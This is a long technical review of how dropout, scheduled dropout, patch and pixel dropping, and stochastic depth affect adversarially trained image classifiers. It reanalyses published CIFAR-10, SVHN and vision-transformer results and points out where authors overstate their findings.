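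Robustness can get worse as the training set grows, because an attacker can move a new input onto a nearby training example and make the model reproduce that example's noise. More data gives the attacker more examples to choose from. With 100 within reach, the noisiest is typically about 2.7 standard deviations off.

This seems to be a strong argument for regularisation, but it probably does not explain robust overfitting on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues found that images with different labels were too far apart for an attacker to turn one into the other. Dropout also does not necessarily prevent an exact fit, since Dong and colleagues' networks could still memorise random labels when trained with it.

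Another kind of theory bounds the robust error using the size of the weights. For linear regression, the root-mean-square error under an ℓ∞ attack of size ε is at most the clean root-mean-square error plus ε‖w‖₁. Ribeiro and colleagues prove a version of this bound for models that fit the training data exactly. A ridge or dropout penalty limits squared weights, which gives much weaker control over ‖w‖₁. With d features, ‖w‖₁ can be up to √d times as large as ‖w‖₂, or about 55 times for the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. This is why Ribeiro and colleagues' bound for models that minimise ‖w‖₂ but face ℓ∞ attacks grows with √d.

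Some norm-based results for deep networks concern only clean error. *Boosting Adversarial Training via Fisher-Rao Norm-based Regularization*, by Yin and Ruan, bounds how well a class of networks can fit random noise, using a measure of network size that depends on the outputs. The bounds help to analyse why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, but they apply to the loss on clean images and do not limit the robust error.

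### Deep networks

In a deep network, dropout usually acts on hidden units rather than on the inputs. Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, show that it then has two separate effects. The *explicit* effect is the change in the average training loss, as in linear regression. For dropout on one layer with outputs hₖ, it is approximately

½ · p/(1 − p) · Σₖ hₖ² · ∂²L/∂hₖ²

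The second derivative measures how sharply the loss curves when unit k changes. For linear regression, it equals 2wⱼ², which gives the exact penalty from before. Wei and colleagues simplify the formula further to penalise the sensitivity of the network's outputs to its hidden units, especially for classes whose predicted probability is not close to 0 or 1.

An attack depends on the network's sensitivity to its input, which can be quite different from its sensitivity to dropped units. The network with two hidden units from the discussion of masks has outputs 3x and −2x, which add up to x. With squared error, its dropout penalty is proportional to 9x² + 4x² = 13x², compared with x² for a network with a single hidden unit that outputs x. Both networks compute the same function, so they are equally easy to attack. Dropout would strongly favour the second network without gaining any robustness.

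The dropout penalty can also be low when the slope is steep. If a hidden unit outputs 10x and the training input is x = 0.01, its contribution is only 0.1, so the penalty is small. But an attacker who raises x by 0.1 raises the output by 1. Small features cause the same problem in linear regression.

The *implicit* effect comes from the randomness of the updates, each of which uses only one mask per example. Wei and colleagues reduced this randomness by averaging the loss over k masks, which leaves the training objective unchanged. Recurrent language models trained on two standard text collections predicted new text worse as k increased, so the objective alone does not explain dropout's benefit. Performance recovered when the researchers added suitable noise back to the gradients. Even with 32 masks, the models overfitted less than without dropout, so the explicit effect also helps.

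Their experiments did not include attacks, but they suggest a precaution for adversarial training. Averaging over several dropout masks can make an attack's gradients less noisy, but using the same average for the weight update may lose part of the benefit of dropout. Someone who wants a more reliable attack could average over masks for the attack and use a single mask for the update.

Theory also links dropout to smoothness. *What training reveals about neural network complexity* (Loukas, Poiitis and Jegelka, 2021) studies networks whose first-layer biases (the constants added to each unit's total) change slowly and steadily late in training. With dropout, this behaviour can be used to get a tighter estimate of the network's global Lipschitz constant, and from it a bound on how well the network generalises to clean data. The result makes it easier to estimate a network's smoothness from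 its training, but it does not show that dropout lowers the constant and so makes the network smoother.

None of these theorems covers a deep network trained with both dropout and attacks, and each half of the problem is already difficult. *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* (2024) notes that there is little theory even for ordinary gradient training with dropout. In some networks with one hidden layer, averaging over masks is known to penalise the nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values, which is small for simple, low-rank matrices), but that analysis leaves out the noise in the updates. For adversarial training, Donhauser and colleagues' proofs rely on an exact formula for the worst attack, which deep networks lack. A combined theorem would also have to specify whether the attack uses the same mask as the weight update, because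 that changes how strong the attack is.

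## What happened when dropout was added to PGD training and TRADES?

No theorem answers this question for deep networks, so the best evidence is an experiment by Yang and colleagues. They trained a large image network on two datasets with PGD training, two settings of TRADES and a related method called robust self-training, each with and without dropout. Dropout raised clean accuracy in all eight comparisons and robust accuracy in six, including all four with TRADES. Robust accuracy fell only on CIFAR-10, slightly with PGD training and by 1.5 points with robust self-training.

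These results are encouraging, but each comes from a single training run with an unusual recipe. Yang and colleagues also describe them more favourably than their own figures justify.

### The set-up

Yang and colleagues chose SVHN and CIFAR-10 because the best robust networks on these datasets were still clearly less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks. They used a wide residual network with 40 layers and a width factor of 10 (WRN-40-10). The perturbation radius was 0.031 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, just under 8/255. The drop rate was 0.5 on SVHN and 0.2 on CIFAR-10. They do not explain these rates or report results for others.

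Training lasted 60 epochs on SVHN and 120 on CIFAR-10, without weight decay or momentum (a common setting that carries part of each weight update into the next). Robust accuracy was measured using ten steps of PGD, each of size ε/5.

Robust self-training is a misleading name here, because Yang and colleagues left out the extra images with machine-generated labels so that every method had the same data. This reduces the loss to

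L(f(x), y) + λ · max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x′), y)

This amounts to PGD training on a mix of clean and attacked images, with the attacked ones counting λ times as much. The loss differs from the TRADES loss only in that it compares the prediction for the attacked image with the correct label, rather than with the prediction for the clean image. Yang and colleagues used λ = 2 in the dropout experiment.

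### How they estimated the local Lipschitz constant

For each test image xᵢ, Yang and colleagues searched for the nearby image x′ᵢ that changes the network's outputs most relative to the size of the alteration. They then averaged the result over all n test images:

(1/n) · Σᵢ max over ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖f(xᵢ) − f(x′ᵢ)‖₁ / ‖xᵢ − x′ᵢ‖∞

The numerator is the sum of the absolute changes in all ten outputs, and the denominator is the largest change to any pixel value. If the largest pixel change is 0.02 and the outputs change by 0.3 in total, the ratio is 15. The search works like PGD, again with ten steps of ε/5, but it increases this ratio instead of the loss.

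Such a search can miss the steepest direction, so the estimate may be too low but never too high. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) note in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* that computing the exact constant is NP-hard and impractical for large networks, and that gradient-based approximations give no strict upper bound. Their method gives one, but they develop it for plain feedforward networks and ℓ2 distances, so it would not directly replace the estimate here.

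The constant also depends on the scale of the outputs. Doubling every output would double the constant without changing any predicted label. It is therefore an imperfect guide to robustness, as a NeurIPS reviewer of Yang and colleagues' paper pointed out with examples from its tables. On Restricted ImageNet, for instance, TRADES with β = 1 had a constant of 2,145 and robust self-training with λ = 1 had one of 355, yet their robust accuracies were 79.9% and 79.7%.

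### The results

Each cell below gives the figure without dropout and then the figure with it. Accuracies are percentages, and gaps are in percentage points. The results for SVHN, with a drop rate of 0.5, were:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Lipschitz constant | Clean gap | Robust gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.85 → 96.66 | 2.66 → 1.52 | 149.82 → 152.38 | 4.15 → 3.34 | 0.87 → 1.22 |
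| PGD training | 91.68 → 93.05 | 54.17 → 57.90 | 16.51 → 11.68 | 5.11 → −0.14 | 25.74 → 6.48 |
| Robust self-training | 92.39 → 95.19 | 51.39 → 55.22 | 23.17 → 17.59 | 6.86 → 1.90 | 36.02 → 11.30 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 91.85 → 94.00 | 54.37 → 62.41 | 10.15 → 4.99 | 7.48 → 0.48 | 33.33 → 7.91 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 91.83 → 93.46 | 58.12 → 63.24 | 5.20 → 3.30 | 5.35 → 0.45 | 23.88 → 5.97 |

On CIFAR-10, with a drop rate of 0.2, they were:

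| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Lipschitz constant | Clean gap | Robust gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.81 → 93.87 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 425.71 → 384.48 | 6.19 → 6.13 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| PGD training | 83.51 → 85.20 | 43.51 → 43.07 | 26.23 → 31.59 | 16.33 → 14.51 | 49.94 → 44.05 |
| Robust self-training | 83.87 → 85.49 | 41.75 → 40.24 | 23.80 → 34.45 | 15.86 → 14.00 | 43.54 → 33.07 |
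| TRADES, β = 3 | 85.55 → 86.43 | 46.63 → 49.01 | 22.42 → 14.69 | 14.23 → 12.59 | 47.67 → 35.03 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46 → 84.69 | 48.58 → 52.32 | 13.05 → 8.13 | 14.47 → 11.91 | 42.65 → 26.49 |

On SVHN, dropout improved all four robust networks on every measure, even though the PGD-trained one already underfitted somewhat without it. Robust self-training with dropout came within 1.5 points of ordinary training's clean accuracy.

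Results on CIFAR-10 were more mixed. Dropout raised the robust accuracy of TRADES by 2.4 points with β = 3 and by 3.7 points with β = 6. PGD training lost 0.4 points, which is within the sampling error of about half a point for an accuracy near 50% on 10,000 test images. Robust self-training lost 1.5 points, which is harder to attribute to sampling error, though a second run might not reproduce it. Clean accuracy rose by 0.2 to 1.7 points for the robust methods and by 0.06 points for ordinary training, which remained 7 to 9 points ahead.

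For the robust methods, robust accuracy and the Lipschitz constant always moved in opposite directions. Both numbers come from short gradient searches around the same images, so they don't really confirm each other independently. If dropout made those searches less effective, the network would look both smoother and more robust.

### Claims that go further than the figures

In Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, adding dropout raised the test local Lipschitz constant by 20% for PGD training and by 45% for robust self-training. It also raised the constant slightly for ordinary training on SVHN. Yet they write that dropout "decreases the test local Lipschitzness of all methods". Elsewhere in the paper they claim, correctly, only that dropout sometimes makes networks smoother. A NeurIPS reviewer quoted the stronger claim as a finding.

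They also say that dropout improves generalisation "all round", including robust accuracy, but robust accuracy fell for two of the four robust methods on CIFAR-10. In their introduction, they single out TRADES and robust self-training as methods that dropout improves in clean accuracy, robust accuracy and smoothness. That is true of TRADES on both datasets, but robust self-training got worse on two of the three measures on CIFAR-10.

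The paper's text understates the best robust accuracy on SVHN with dropout. It gives 62.41%, from TRADES with β = 3, but β = 6 reached 63.24%.

### Where the narrower gaps came from

Much of the case that Yang and colleagues make for dropout rests on narrower generalisation gaps. A gap can narrow because the network does better on test images or because it does worse on training images, and only the former helps anyone who uses it. The accuracy on attacked training images makes it possible to separate the two:

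| Dataset and method | Attacked training accuracy | Change in training accuracy | Change in test accuracy | Change in robust gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, PGD training | 79.91 → 64.38 | −15.53 | +3.73 | −19.26 |
| SVHN, robust self-training | 87.41 → 66.52 | −20.89 | +3.83 | −24.72 |
| SVHN, TRADES, β = 3 | 87.70 → 70.32 | −17.38 | +8.04 | −25.42 |
| SVHN, TRADES, β = 6 | 82.00 → 69.21 | −12.79 | +5.12 | −17.91 |
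| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 93.45 → 87.12 | −6.33 | −0.44 | −5.89 |
| CIFAR-10, robust self-training | 85.29 → 73.31 | −11.98 | −1.51 | −10.47 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES, β = 3 | 94.30 → 84.04 | −10.26 | +2.38 | −12.64 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES, β = 6 | 91.23 → 78.81 | −12.42 | +3.74 | −16.16 |

In every row, at least two thirds of the reduction in the gap came from lower training accuracy. The gap can therefore be misleading. With robust self-training on CIFAR-10, it narrowed by more than 10 points while the network became less robust on test images.

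On CIFAR-10, adding dropout to PGD training reduced the gap between clean training and test accuracy by 1.8 points. Nearly all of this reduction came from higher test accuracy, since training accuracy only fell from 99.84% to 99.71%. Dropout also narrowed the gap for TRADES with β = 6, but mostly by lowering clean training accuracy, which fell by 2.3 points while clean test accuracy rose by only 0.2 points.

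A drop rate of 0.5 may have been too high for PGD training on SVHN. With dropout, the network did slightly worse on clean training images than on clean test images, and it misclassified more than a third of the attacked training images. A lower rate might have kept the gain in test accuracy without making the network underfit. (Yang and colleagues do not say whether dropout was off when they measured training accuracy. If it was on, some of the fall is only an effect of the masks.)

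### Is it just another point on the trade-off?

Dropout is only worth adding to TRADES if it does something that a different β could not.

Dropout seems to have improved both clean and robust accuracy for TRADES. On CIFAR-10, TRADES with β = 3 and dropout reached 86.43% clean and 49.01% robust accuracy, higher on both measures than any of the three settings Yang and colleagues trained without dropout. One of those settings, β = 1, gave 84.96% clean and 43.66% robust accuracy.

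The result for robust self-training looks much more like a trade of robust accuracy for clean accuracy. With λ = 2, dropout raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 83.87% to 85.49% and lowered robust accuracy from 41.75% to 40.24%. Lowering λ to 0.5 without dropout, which gives attacked images a quarter of their weight, had nearly the same effect, with 85.11% clean and 39.58% robust accuracy. Dropout was slightly better on both measures, but by less than 0.7 percentage points.

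### Why might TRADES have gained more?

Yang and colleagues do not explain why TRADES gained more, and their experiment cannot settle it. The explanations that follow are conjecture.

Dropout may have weakened the training attacks in PGD training and robust self-training. Yang and colleagues used the public TRADES code, so dropout was probably off during the TRADES attacks. The other two methods may instead have drawn new dropout masks at each attack step, which would have made their training examples easier. Networks trained on weaker attacks tend to have higher clean accuracy, lower robust accuracy and steeper outputs, as both methods did on CIFAR-10. But both became more robust on SVHN, even though the drop rate of 0.5 used there should disturb an attack more than the 0.2 used on CIFAR-10. Perhaps the benefit of less overfitting outweighed the weaker attacks on SVHN, but that is a further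 assumption.

Another possible explanation is the TRADES penalty. If its two predictions used different masks, the penalty also pushed thinned networks to agree, much as R-Drop does. Robust self-training has a loss term for clean images, like TRADES, but doesn't compare two predictions. On CIFAR-10 it behaved like PGD training, which suggests that TRADES behaved differently because it compares predictions. This evidence is weak, though, because robust self-training started with a learning rate of 0.001 on that dataset, while the other methods started with 0.01.

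The targets for attacked images may matter too. In PGD training and robust self-training, the target is always full confidence in the correct label. In TRADES, the target is the network's prediction for the clean image, so if dropout makes that prediction less confident during training, the network has a less extreme target to fit. This explanation is at least plausible, because Dong and colleagues reduced robust overfitting with a penalty that also discouraged overconfident predictions.

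Two extra runs would help choose between these explanations. PGD training with dropout switched off during the attack would test the first, and TRADES with the same mask for both predictions would test the second. Both would be easier to interpret on CIFAR-10, where PGD training and TRADES started with the same learning rate, than on SVHN, where the rate for TRADES was ten times as high.

### How much weight can single runs bear?

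The appendix to Yang and colleagues' paper lists PGD training on SVHN without dropout twice, apparently by accident. One entry has a clean accuracy of 91.68% and a Lipschitz constant of 16.51, and the other has 92.45% and 13.03. Clean accuracy does not depend on the attack used for testing, so the entries must describe different networks, or one network at different points in training.

The measured effect of dropout depends on the baseline. Clean accuracy with dropout was 93.05%, which is 1.4 points above the first baseline but only 0.6 above the second. The constant with dropout was 11.68, which is 29% below the first baseline's and 10% below the second's. The gain in robustness varies less between baselines. Under the multi-targeted attack, a stronger test that aims at each wrong label separately with 20 steps per label, robust accuracy was 52.44% with dropout and 49.22% or 49.47% without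 it.

That attack did not reverse any of the eight changes in robust accuracy. TRADES still gained 7.7 points (β = 3) and 5.7 points (β = 6) on SVHN, and 1.9 and 3.7 points, respectively, on CIFAR-10. A reviewer who had objected to the ten-step PGD test accepted this one as strong enough.

A more serious problem is that Yang and colleagues trained without weight decay, which made a large difference to robust accuracy in Pang and colleagues' experiments. Some of dropout's benefit may therefore come from doing the same job as weight decay, which most people already use. Yang and colleagues' networks were also not especially robust. Their best CIFAR-10 result with dropout was 52.3% robust accuracy, while Rice and colleagues' PGD-trained wide residual network reached 56.8% at its best epoch, with almost the same ε. The comparison is rough because the two experiments differ in more than weight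 decay.

It is also unclear which epoch's network Yang and colleagues tested, so some of the gain may come only from delaying robust overfitting. Two NeurIPS reviewers asked for a comparison between dropout and early stopping, but the paper does not include one. Anyone who repeats the experiment should check the released code to find out which epoch's network was tested and whether dropout was active during the training attacks, and should save a network after every epoch.

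### Related experiments

An experiment with a dropout variant also found a small effect on PGD training. *Informative Dropout for Robust Representation Learning* (2020) describes a method that varies the chance of dropping a unit according to the image, so that the network relies more on shape and less on texture. In tests on CIFAR-10 with PGD attacks at ε = 8/255, the variant raised the accuracy of a PGD-trained network by about 1 point. In networks without adversarial training, it helped against small perturbations but not large ones. The method drops different units from standard dropout, so the experiment does not replicate Yang and colleagues' result. But the variant's gain of about 1 point and standard dropout's loss of 0.4 both suggest that dropout does not change the robustness of PGD training on CIFAR-10 very much.

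Results for single-step training are less favourable. Vivek and Babu report that earlier researchers who used a dropout layer in single-step adversarial training saw no significant improvement in robustness. Vivek and Babu got better results by placing dropout throughout the network, but when they varied the drop rate on MNIST, rates above a certain point lowered both clean and robust accuracy. Their experiment does not establish a suitable rate for PGD training or TRADES, but it is a reason to test more than one.

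Dong and colleagues found that dropout hardly affected the ability of TRADES to memorise attacked images. This seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' results, in which dropout lowered the accuracy of TRADES on attacked training images by 10 to 17 points. The two results may be compatible if dropout slows memorisation without preventing it. Yang and colleagues trained without momentum, so their networks with dropout may have had less opportunity to catch up with those without it. If that is the reason, longer training would bring back some of the overfitting, and a gain measured after 120 epochs might be smaller after 200.

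## Does it matter where, when and in what form units are dropped?

In Yang and colleagues' experiments with multi-step training, dropout changed robust accuracy by less than 4 points on CIFAR-10 and by up to 8 on SVHN. Dropout can have a much larger effect in single-step training, where Vivek and Babu raised accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 from almost zero to 46% by placing dropout throughout the network and phasing it out during training. Other researchers have dropped layers, attention gradients, image patches and pixels. Several of these methods seem to work mainly by changing the training attack, so they are weak evidence about dropout as a regulariser.

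### Why single-step training collapses

FGSM's single step of size ε works only if the loss is still high where the step ends. Suppose the loss on an image is 0.1. In the direction of the attack, it rises to 2 at a distance of 3 brightness levels and falls to 0.05 at a distance of 8. With ε = 8, FGSM jumps over the peak and produces an image that is easier for the network to classify than the original. PGD with steps of 2 levels would go back and forth between distances of 2 and 4, where the loss is high.

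FGSM training favours this shape because it lowers the training loss, even though it doesn't make the network robust. This causes the catastrophic overfitting that Li and colleagues saw in their FGSM experiment. *Fast is better than free* (2020), which introduced the term, notes that accuracy under PGD drops to 0% even on training images. When a CIFAR-10 network in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) collapsed, its accuracy under FGSM jumped on both training and test images, so comparing the two would not have revealed that the network had overfitted to the attack. A partial remedy is to check PGD accuracy on a small batch of training images and stop training when it drops.

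Vivek and Babu detect the failure with a *loss ratio*:

R = loss on attacked images / loss on the same images unaltered

A perfect attack never has a ratio below 1, because the attacker can always leave the image unchanged. A ratio below 1 therefore proves that the attack has failed. In the example above, FGSM has a ratio of 0.5, while the best attack would have a ratio of 20. A ratio above 1 is less informative, since the attack may still be far from the worst case.

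They tracked this ratio while training a small convolutional network on MNIST. With FGSM training, the ratio rose, then fell quickly, and was below 1 after about 2,000 weight updates. With PGD training, it rose and levelled off. They also measured the loss on FGSM images made with a separate, normally trained network. That loss began to rise when the ratio began to fall. They concluded that the network was overfitting to its own FGSM examples, so they tried dropout.

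The diagnosis is open to question, because the rising loss on the separate FGSM images shows that the network was losing robustness, but not that it had memorised particular training images. In the thesis *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, Lin (2025) links the collapse to "abnormal" adversarial examples, which fail to mislead the classifier. Training on them distorts the decision boundary further and creates more of them, and suppressing them can prevent the collapse. However, Lin also argues that ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting all involve memorising particular training patterns. If so, a regulariser may be able to correct part of the problem after all.

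### Dropout everywhere, then nowhere

Vivek and Babu's algorithm puts a dropout layer after every non-linear layer and starts with a high drop rate. For each batch, it does the following:

1. Replace all the clean images with FGSM images computed from the current weights.
2. Update the weights once on those images.
3. Lower the drop rate in every dropout layer according to the schedule.

The drop rate after t of T updates is

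p(t) = max(0, P · (1 − t / (r·T)))

where P is the starting rate and r is the share of training that uses dropout. For CIFAR-10, they used P = 0.5 and r = 0.5 over 100 epochs. The rate was therefore 0.5 at the start, 0.25 after 25 epochs and 0 from epoch 50 onwards. After convolutions they used a form of dropout that, in PyTorch, removes all the outputs of a filter together.

The published algorithm does not specify whether dropout is on while FGSM computes its gradient, or whether the attack and the weight update share a mask. At the starting rate of 0.8 used on MNIST, fresh masks would make the attack very noisy, so anyone reproducing the method should check both settings.

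To test placement, the paper trains the MNIST network, which has two convolutional layers followed by one hidden fully connected layer, at a range of fixed drop rates. Dropout after all three layers helped far more against 40-step PGD than dropout only after the fully connected layer, the usual place, and worked best at a fixed rate of 0.4. Neither placement made a normally trained network much more robust, so the benefit depends on combining dropout with training on attacked images.

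The dropout schedule also mattered. Robustness on MNIST rose with the starting dropout rate up to 0.8 and then fell, which Vivek and Babu attribute to underfitting. It was also lower when dropout ended before the halfway point of training. They argue that the network can quickly overfit to the single-step attack early in training, when the learning rate is high. Their schedule used no dropout in the second half of training on MNIST or the last quarter on Fashion-MNIST (a similar dataset of clothing pictures), yet the loss ratio did not decline on either. Perhaps the learning rate was too low by then for the network to collapse.

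It is less clear how much the schedule adds beyond applying dropout in every layer. A rate that falls from 0.8 to zero over half of training averages 0.4 during that half, the same as the best fixed rate. Vivek and Babu prefer a schedule because the right fixed rate depends on the network and is hard to find. But the schedule has two settings to tune instead of one, and they used a different pair for each of their three datasets. They do not report results for a fixed rate on CIFAR-10.

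### How close does it come to PGD training?

The CIFAR-10 results below are for a wide residual network with ε = 8/255:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 7-step PGD | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM training | 94.04% | 0.09% | 159 |
| FGSM training with scheduled dropout | 82.01% | 45.66% | 187 |
| PGD training | 85.70% | 47.23% | 820 |
| TRADES | 87.20% | 50.03% | 1,558 |

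Plain FGSM training had clearly collapsed, since the network classified 98.54% of FGSM-attacked images correctly, a higher share than for clean images. Scheduled dropout prevented this collapse and took less than a quarter of the time of PGD training.

Vivek and Babu describe the results as on par with multi-step training, which is a little generous. The 1.6-point gap in robust accuracy between scheduled dropout and PGD training could be chance, because the scheduled dropout figure is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 1.26 points. But the 3.7-point loss in clean accuracy is much larger than the variation between runs. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, clean accuracy was slightly higher than with PGD training, but robust accuracy was 3.6 and 5.7 points lower.

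Seven steps is also a short attack. Mądry and colleagues' network lost four more points of accuracy when the attack was lengthened from seven steps to twenty. Vivek and Babu did plot accuracy against the number of steps, and it fell slightly before levelling off. They also ran two attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, which search for the smallest ℓ2 change that causes a misclassification. On CIFAR-10 these needed average changes of 0.97 and 0.71 with scheduled dropout, compared with 1.22 and 0.88 after PGD training. By this measure, the network with dropout was about a fifth less robust.

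Later single-step methods did at least as well under stronger attacks. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) tested robustness with 50-step PGD, restarted ten times per image. FGSM training from a random starting point reached 84.32% clean and 45.10% robust accuracy. Adding GradAlign, a penalty that keeps the loss gradient pointing in similar directions at nearby inputs, lowered clean accuracy to 81.00% and raised robust accuracy to 47.58%. The set-ups differ, so the comparison with scheduled dropout is rough, but GradAlign is probably more robust, since it was tested against a stronger attack. At ε = 16/255, robust accuracy was 0% with the random start alone and 28.88% with GradAlign. Vivek and Babu do not report training at that radius on CIFAR-10.

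*Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) criticises scheduled dropout and GradAlign together for needing a lot of extra computation, sometimes as much as multi-step training. This seems unfair to scheduled dropout, which added only 18% to the time for plain FGSM training.

Most later researchers changed the attack's step size, its starting point or the loss. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) surveys these methods and lists dropout scheduling under "Other Approaches" without ranking it. As of 2026, there seems to be no published direct comparison of dropout scheduling with current methods. Dropout can evidently prevent the collapse in some settings, but there is no good reason to choose it over a more recent remedy without testing both.

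### Hiding pixels and patches

Removing parts of the image can also prevent catastrophic overfitting. *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training* (2022) sets randomly chosen pixels to zero and uses the masked image to compute the FGSM attack. Without masking, the method is plain FGSM training and overfits catastrophically.

Masking also works when each image keeps the same mask throughout training. The usual explanations of dropout depend on masks that keep changing, so they do not fit this result well. Masking may work more like a random starting point, because it changes where FGSM computes its gradient.

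In *Towards Efficient Adversarial Training on Vision Transformers*, Wu, Gu and colleagues (2022) dropped whole image patches. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, turns each into a list of numbers and mixes information between them in *attention* layers. It can process any number of patches, so dropping some saves computation. Wu and colleagues trained transformers on ImageNet with single-step attacks from random starting points. Without dropping, training was unstable and accuracy sometimes fell to zero. Randomly removing input patches or applying ordinary dropout after the attention layers made training more stable, but both could lower the final robust accuracy.

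Removing patches during training often reduced robustness severely. Nine transformers were trained with 40% of the patches removed at random and tested on whole images. Their accuracy under 100-step PGD fell by 1.7 to 17.1 points with ε = 2/255 and by 0.6 to 6.4 points with ε = 4/255.

Their own method does not choose at random. At every layer it drops the patches with the least influence on the others, as measured by the attention weights. Dropping 10% per layer leaves 31% of the patches by the last layer of a 12-layer network. The results for the smallest standard transformer, ViT-Tiny, with ε = 2/255 were:

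| Approximate share of computation removed | Random patches | Least influential patches |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.28% | 48.28% |
| 20% | 39.02% | 48.15% |
| 40% | 31.16% | 48.46% |
| 60% | 21.01% | 46.60% |

Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to better attacks, because removing unimportant patches barely disturbs the gradient. The attention-guided method chooses patches based on the image and the weights, so the attack and the weight update should drop mostly the same ones. However, the two methods also drop patches at different depths. Random dropping removes a patch before the network has processed it, while the attention-guided method lets every patch pass information to the others at least once. Randomly dropping patches at every layer would show which difference matters, but Wu and colleagues do not report such a run.

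Pixel dropping can also be a defence without adversarial training. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Dropping Pixels for Adversarial Robustness*, removed random pixel values in training and testing. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with a mix of drop rates was 83.0% accurate when given a tenth of the values, compared with 93.9% for an ordinary network on whole images. Higher drop rates made the network more robust to ℓ∞ attacks with ε = 16/255.

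The attacker in these experiments did not know the test mask and averaged gradients over ten random masks at each step. With 90% of the values removed, a given value is missing from all ten masks 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Its gradient is then zero, so about a third of the image does not change in that step. Averaging over more masks might remove some of the measured robustness. Dropping pixels only during training would not give this protection, because the attacker would face a fixed network.

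### Skipping whole layers

*Stochastic depth* drops entire blocks of layers. In residual networks and transformers, a block adds its output F(z) to its input z. During training, stochastic depth replaces this sum with

z + b · F(z)

where b is 0 with some probability, in which case the input passes through unchanged. All the blocks are normally active at test time.

Dropping blocks can be expected to make the network smoother because it lowers the upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. If F has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5 in each of 12 blocks, the constant of the whole stack is at most 1.5¹², or about 130. With three blocks dropped, it is at most 1.5⁹, or about 38. But all 12 blocks are used at test time, so the deployed network is smoother only if training has also changed its weights.

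*Adversarial robustness through Lipschitz-Guided Stochastic Depth in Neural Networks* (2025) compares a standard CIFAR-10 transformer with two versions that use stochastic depth. The standard network had a clean accuracy of 91.0%. With a drop rate that changed linearly with depth, clean accuracy was 89.27% and robust accuracy under the strongest attack was 24.1%. A schedule designed to lower the Lipschitz constant raised these to 90.88% and 31.1%. Both versions were more robust than the standard network, and the difference between them suggests that it matters which layers are dropped most often. However, the clean accuracies are unusually high for PGD training with ε = 8/255, which suggests ordinary training or a smaller ε. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how stochastic depth would affect the kind of training discussed in the earlier sections.

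*MIMIR* (2023) gives more direct but less detailed evidence. It describes adversarially training CaiT-S36, a 36-block transformer, with different drop rates and a stochastic depth rule. It reports that dropout significantly affected robustness and conjectures that dropout limits overfitting in such a deep network. This is plausible, because Wu and colleagues found that the same design overfitted in single-step training. When they removed random patches, it also lost the least of their nine transformers at ε = 2/255, but not at ε = 4/255.

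Skipping parts of a network can also save time. *Fast Propagation is Better* (2023) samples subnetworks to speed up single-step training.

### Dropping only inside the attack

*When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (Mo, Wu and colleagues, 2022) proposes two methods that randomly drop parts of the attack but do not alter the weight update. Both act as a warm-up, with a drop rate that falls linearly from 1 to 0 over the first 5 to 20 of 40 epochs.

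*Attention random dropping* changes how the attack computes its gradient. An attention layer adds its output A(z) to its input z, so in one dimension the slope of the sum is A′(z) + 1. The method replaces this with

u · A′(z) + 1

where u is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. The network's output does not change. If A′(z) is −3, the true slope is −2, but with u = 0 the attack uses a slope of 1 and moves the wrong way. The published algorithm draws u once per batch, so all ten steps of PGD use the same mask. (Read literally, it also reverses the schedule, because it draws u as 1 with probability p. The text of the paper makes clear that the dropping is meant to decrease.)

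*Perturbation random masking* resets the perturbation to zero on randomly chosen patches before each PGD step. At a masking rate of 1, every patch is reset each time, so the ten-step attack amounts to a single step of 2/255, a quarter of ε. At a rate of 0.5, the perturbation on a patch typically comes from only about two steps. The method therefore has much the same effect as starting with a small ε and raising it gradually, which *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* recommended for networks that are hard to train.

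Mo and colleagues tested ten transformers on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. Four of them show the range of results under AutoAttack:

| Network | Neither method | Attention dropping | Perturbation masking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 49.06% | 49.65% | 50.01% | 50.03% |
| DeiT-Ti | 43.62% | 45.45% | 45.68% | 45.99% |
| Swin-B | 46.89% | 44.38% | 47.25% | 47.50% |
| ConViT-B | 34.21% | 49.16% | 49.28% | 49.33% |

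With both methods, seven of the ten networks gained 0.6 to 2.4 points. The other three, all ConViT designs, gained 15 to 18 points. Their clean accuracy without the warm-up was only 53% to 62%, so training had probably gone badly from the start. Mo and colleagues also found that a transformer without pre-training reached only about 30% accuracy on attacked training images. When a network struggles to fit its training data, an easier start should help it fit better, which is nearly the opposite of what a regulariser does.

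The smaller gains call for some caution, because Mo and colleagues chose the best of four warm-up lengths for each network and method and did not report variation between runs. Their TRADES experiments avoid the selection problem because they always used a ten-epoch warm-up. Accuracy under AutoAttack still rose by 0.6 to 2.1 points on three small transformers, and clean accuracy rose too.

These experiments show that random dropping inside the attack can improve the final network if it is phased out early enough. Adding ordinary dropout to PGD training and leaving it on during the attack weakens the attack too, but without the gradual return to full strength. The experiments do not show what happens when dropout affects the weight update.

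### Masks chosen to do harm

An adversary can also choose the dropout mask. In *Adversarial Dropout for Supervised and Semi-Supervised Learning*, Park, Park and colleagues (2017) start with a random mask and switch a limited share of the units on or off to increase the loss as much as possible. Without the limit, the adversary could disconnect the whole layer, and the network would learn nothing.

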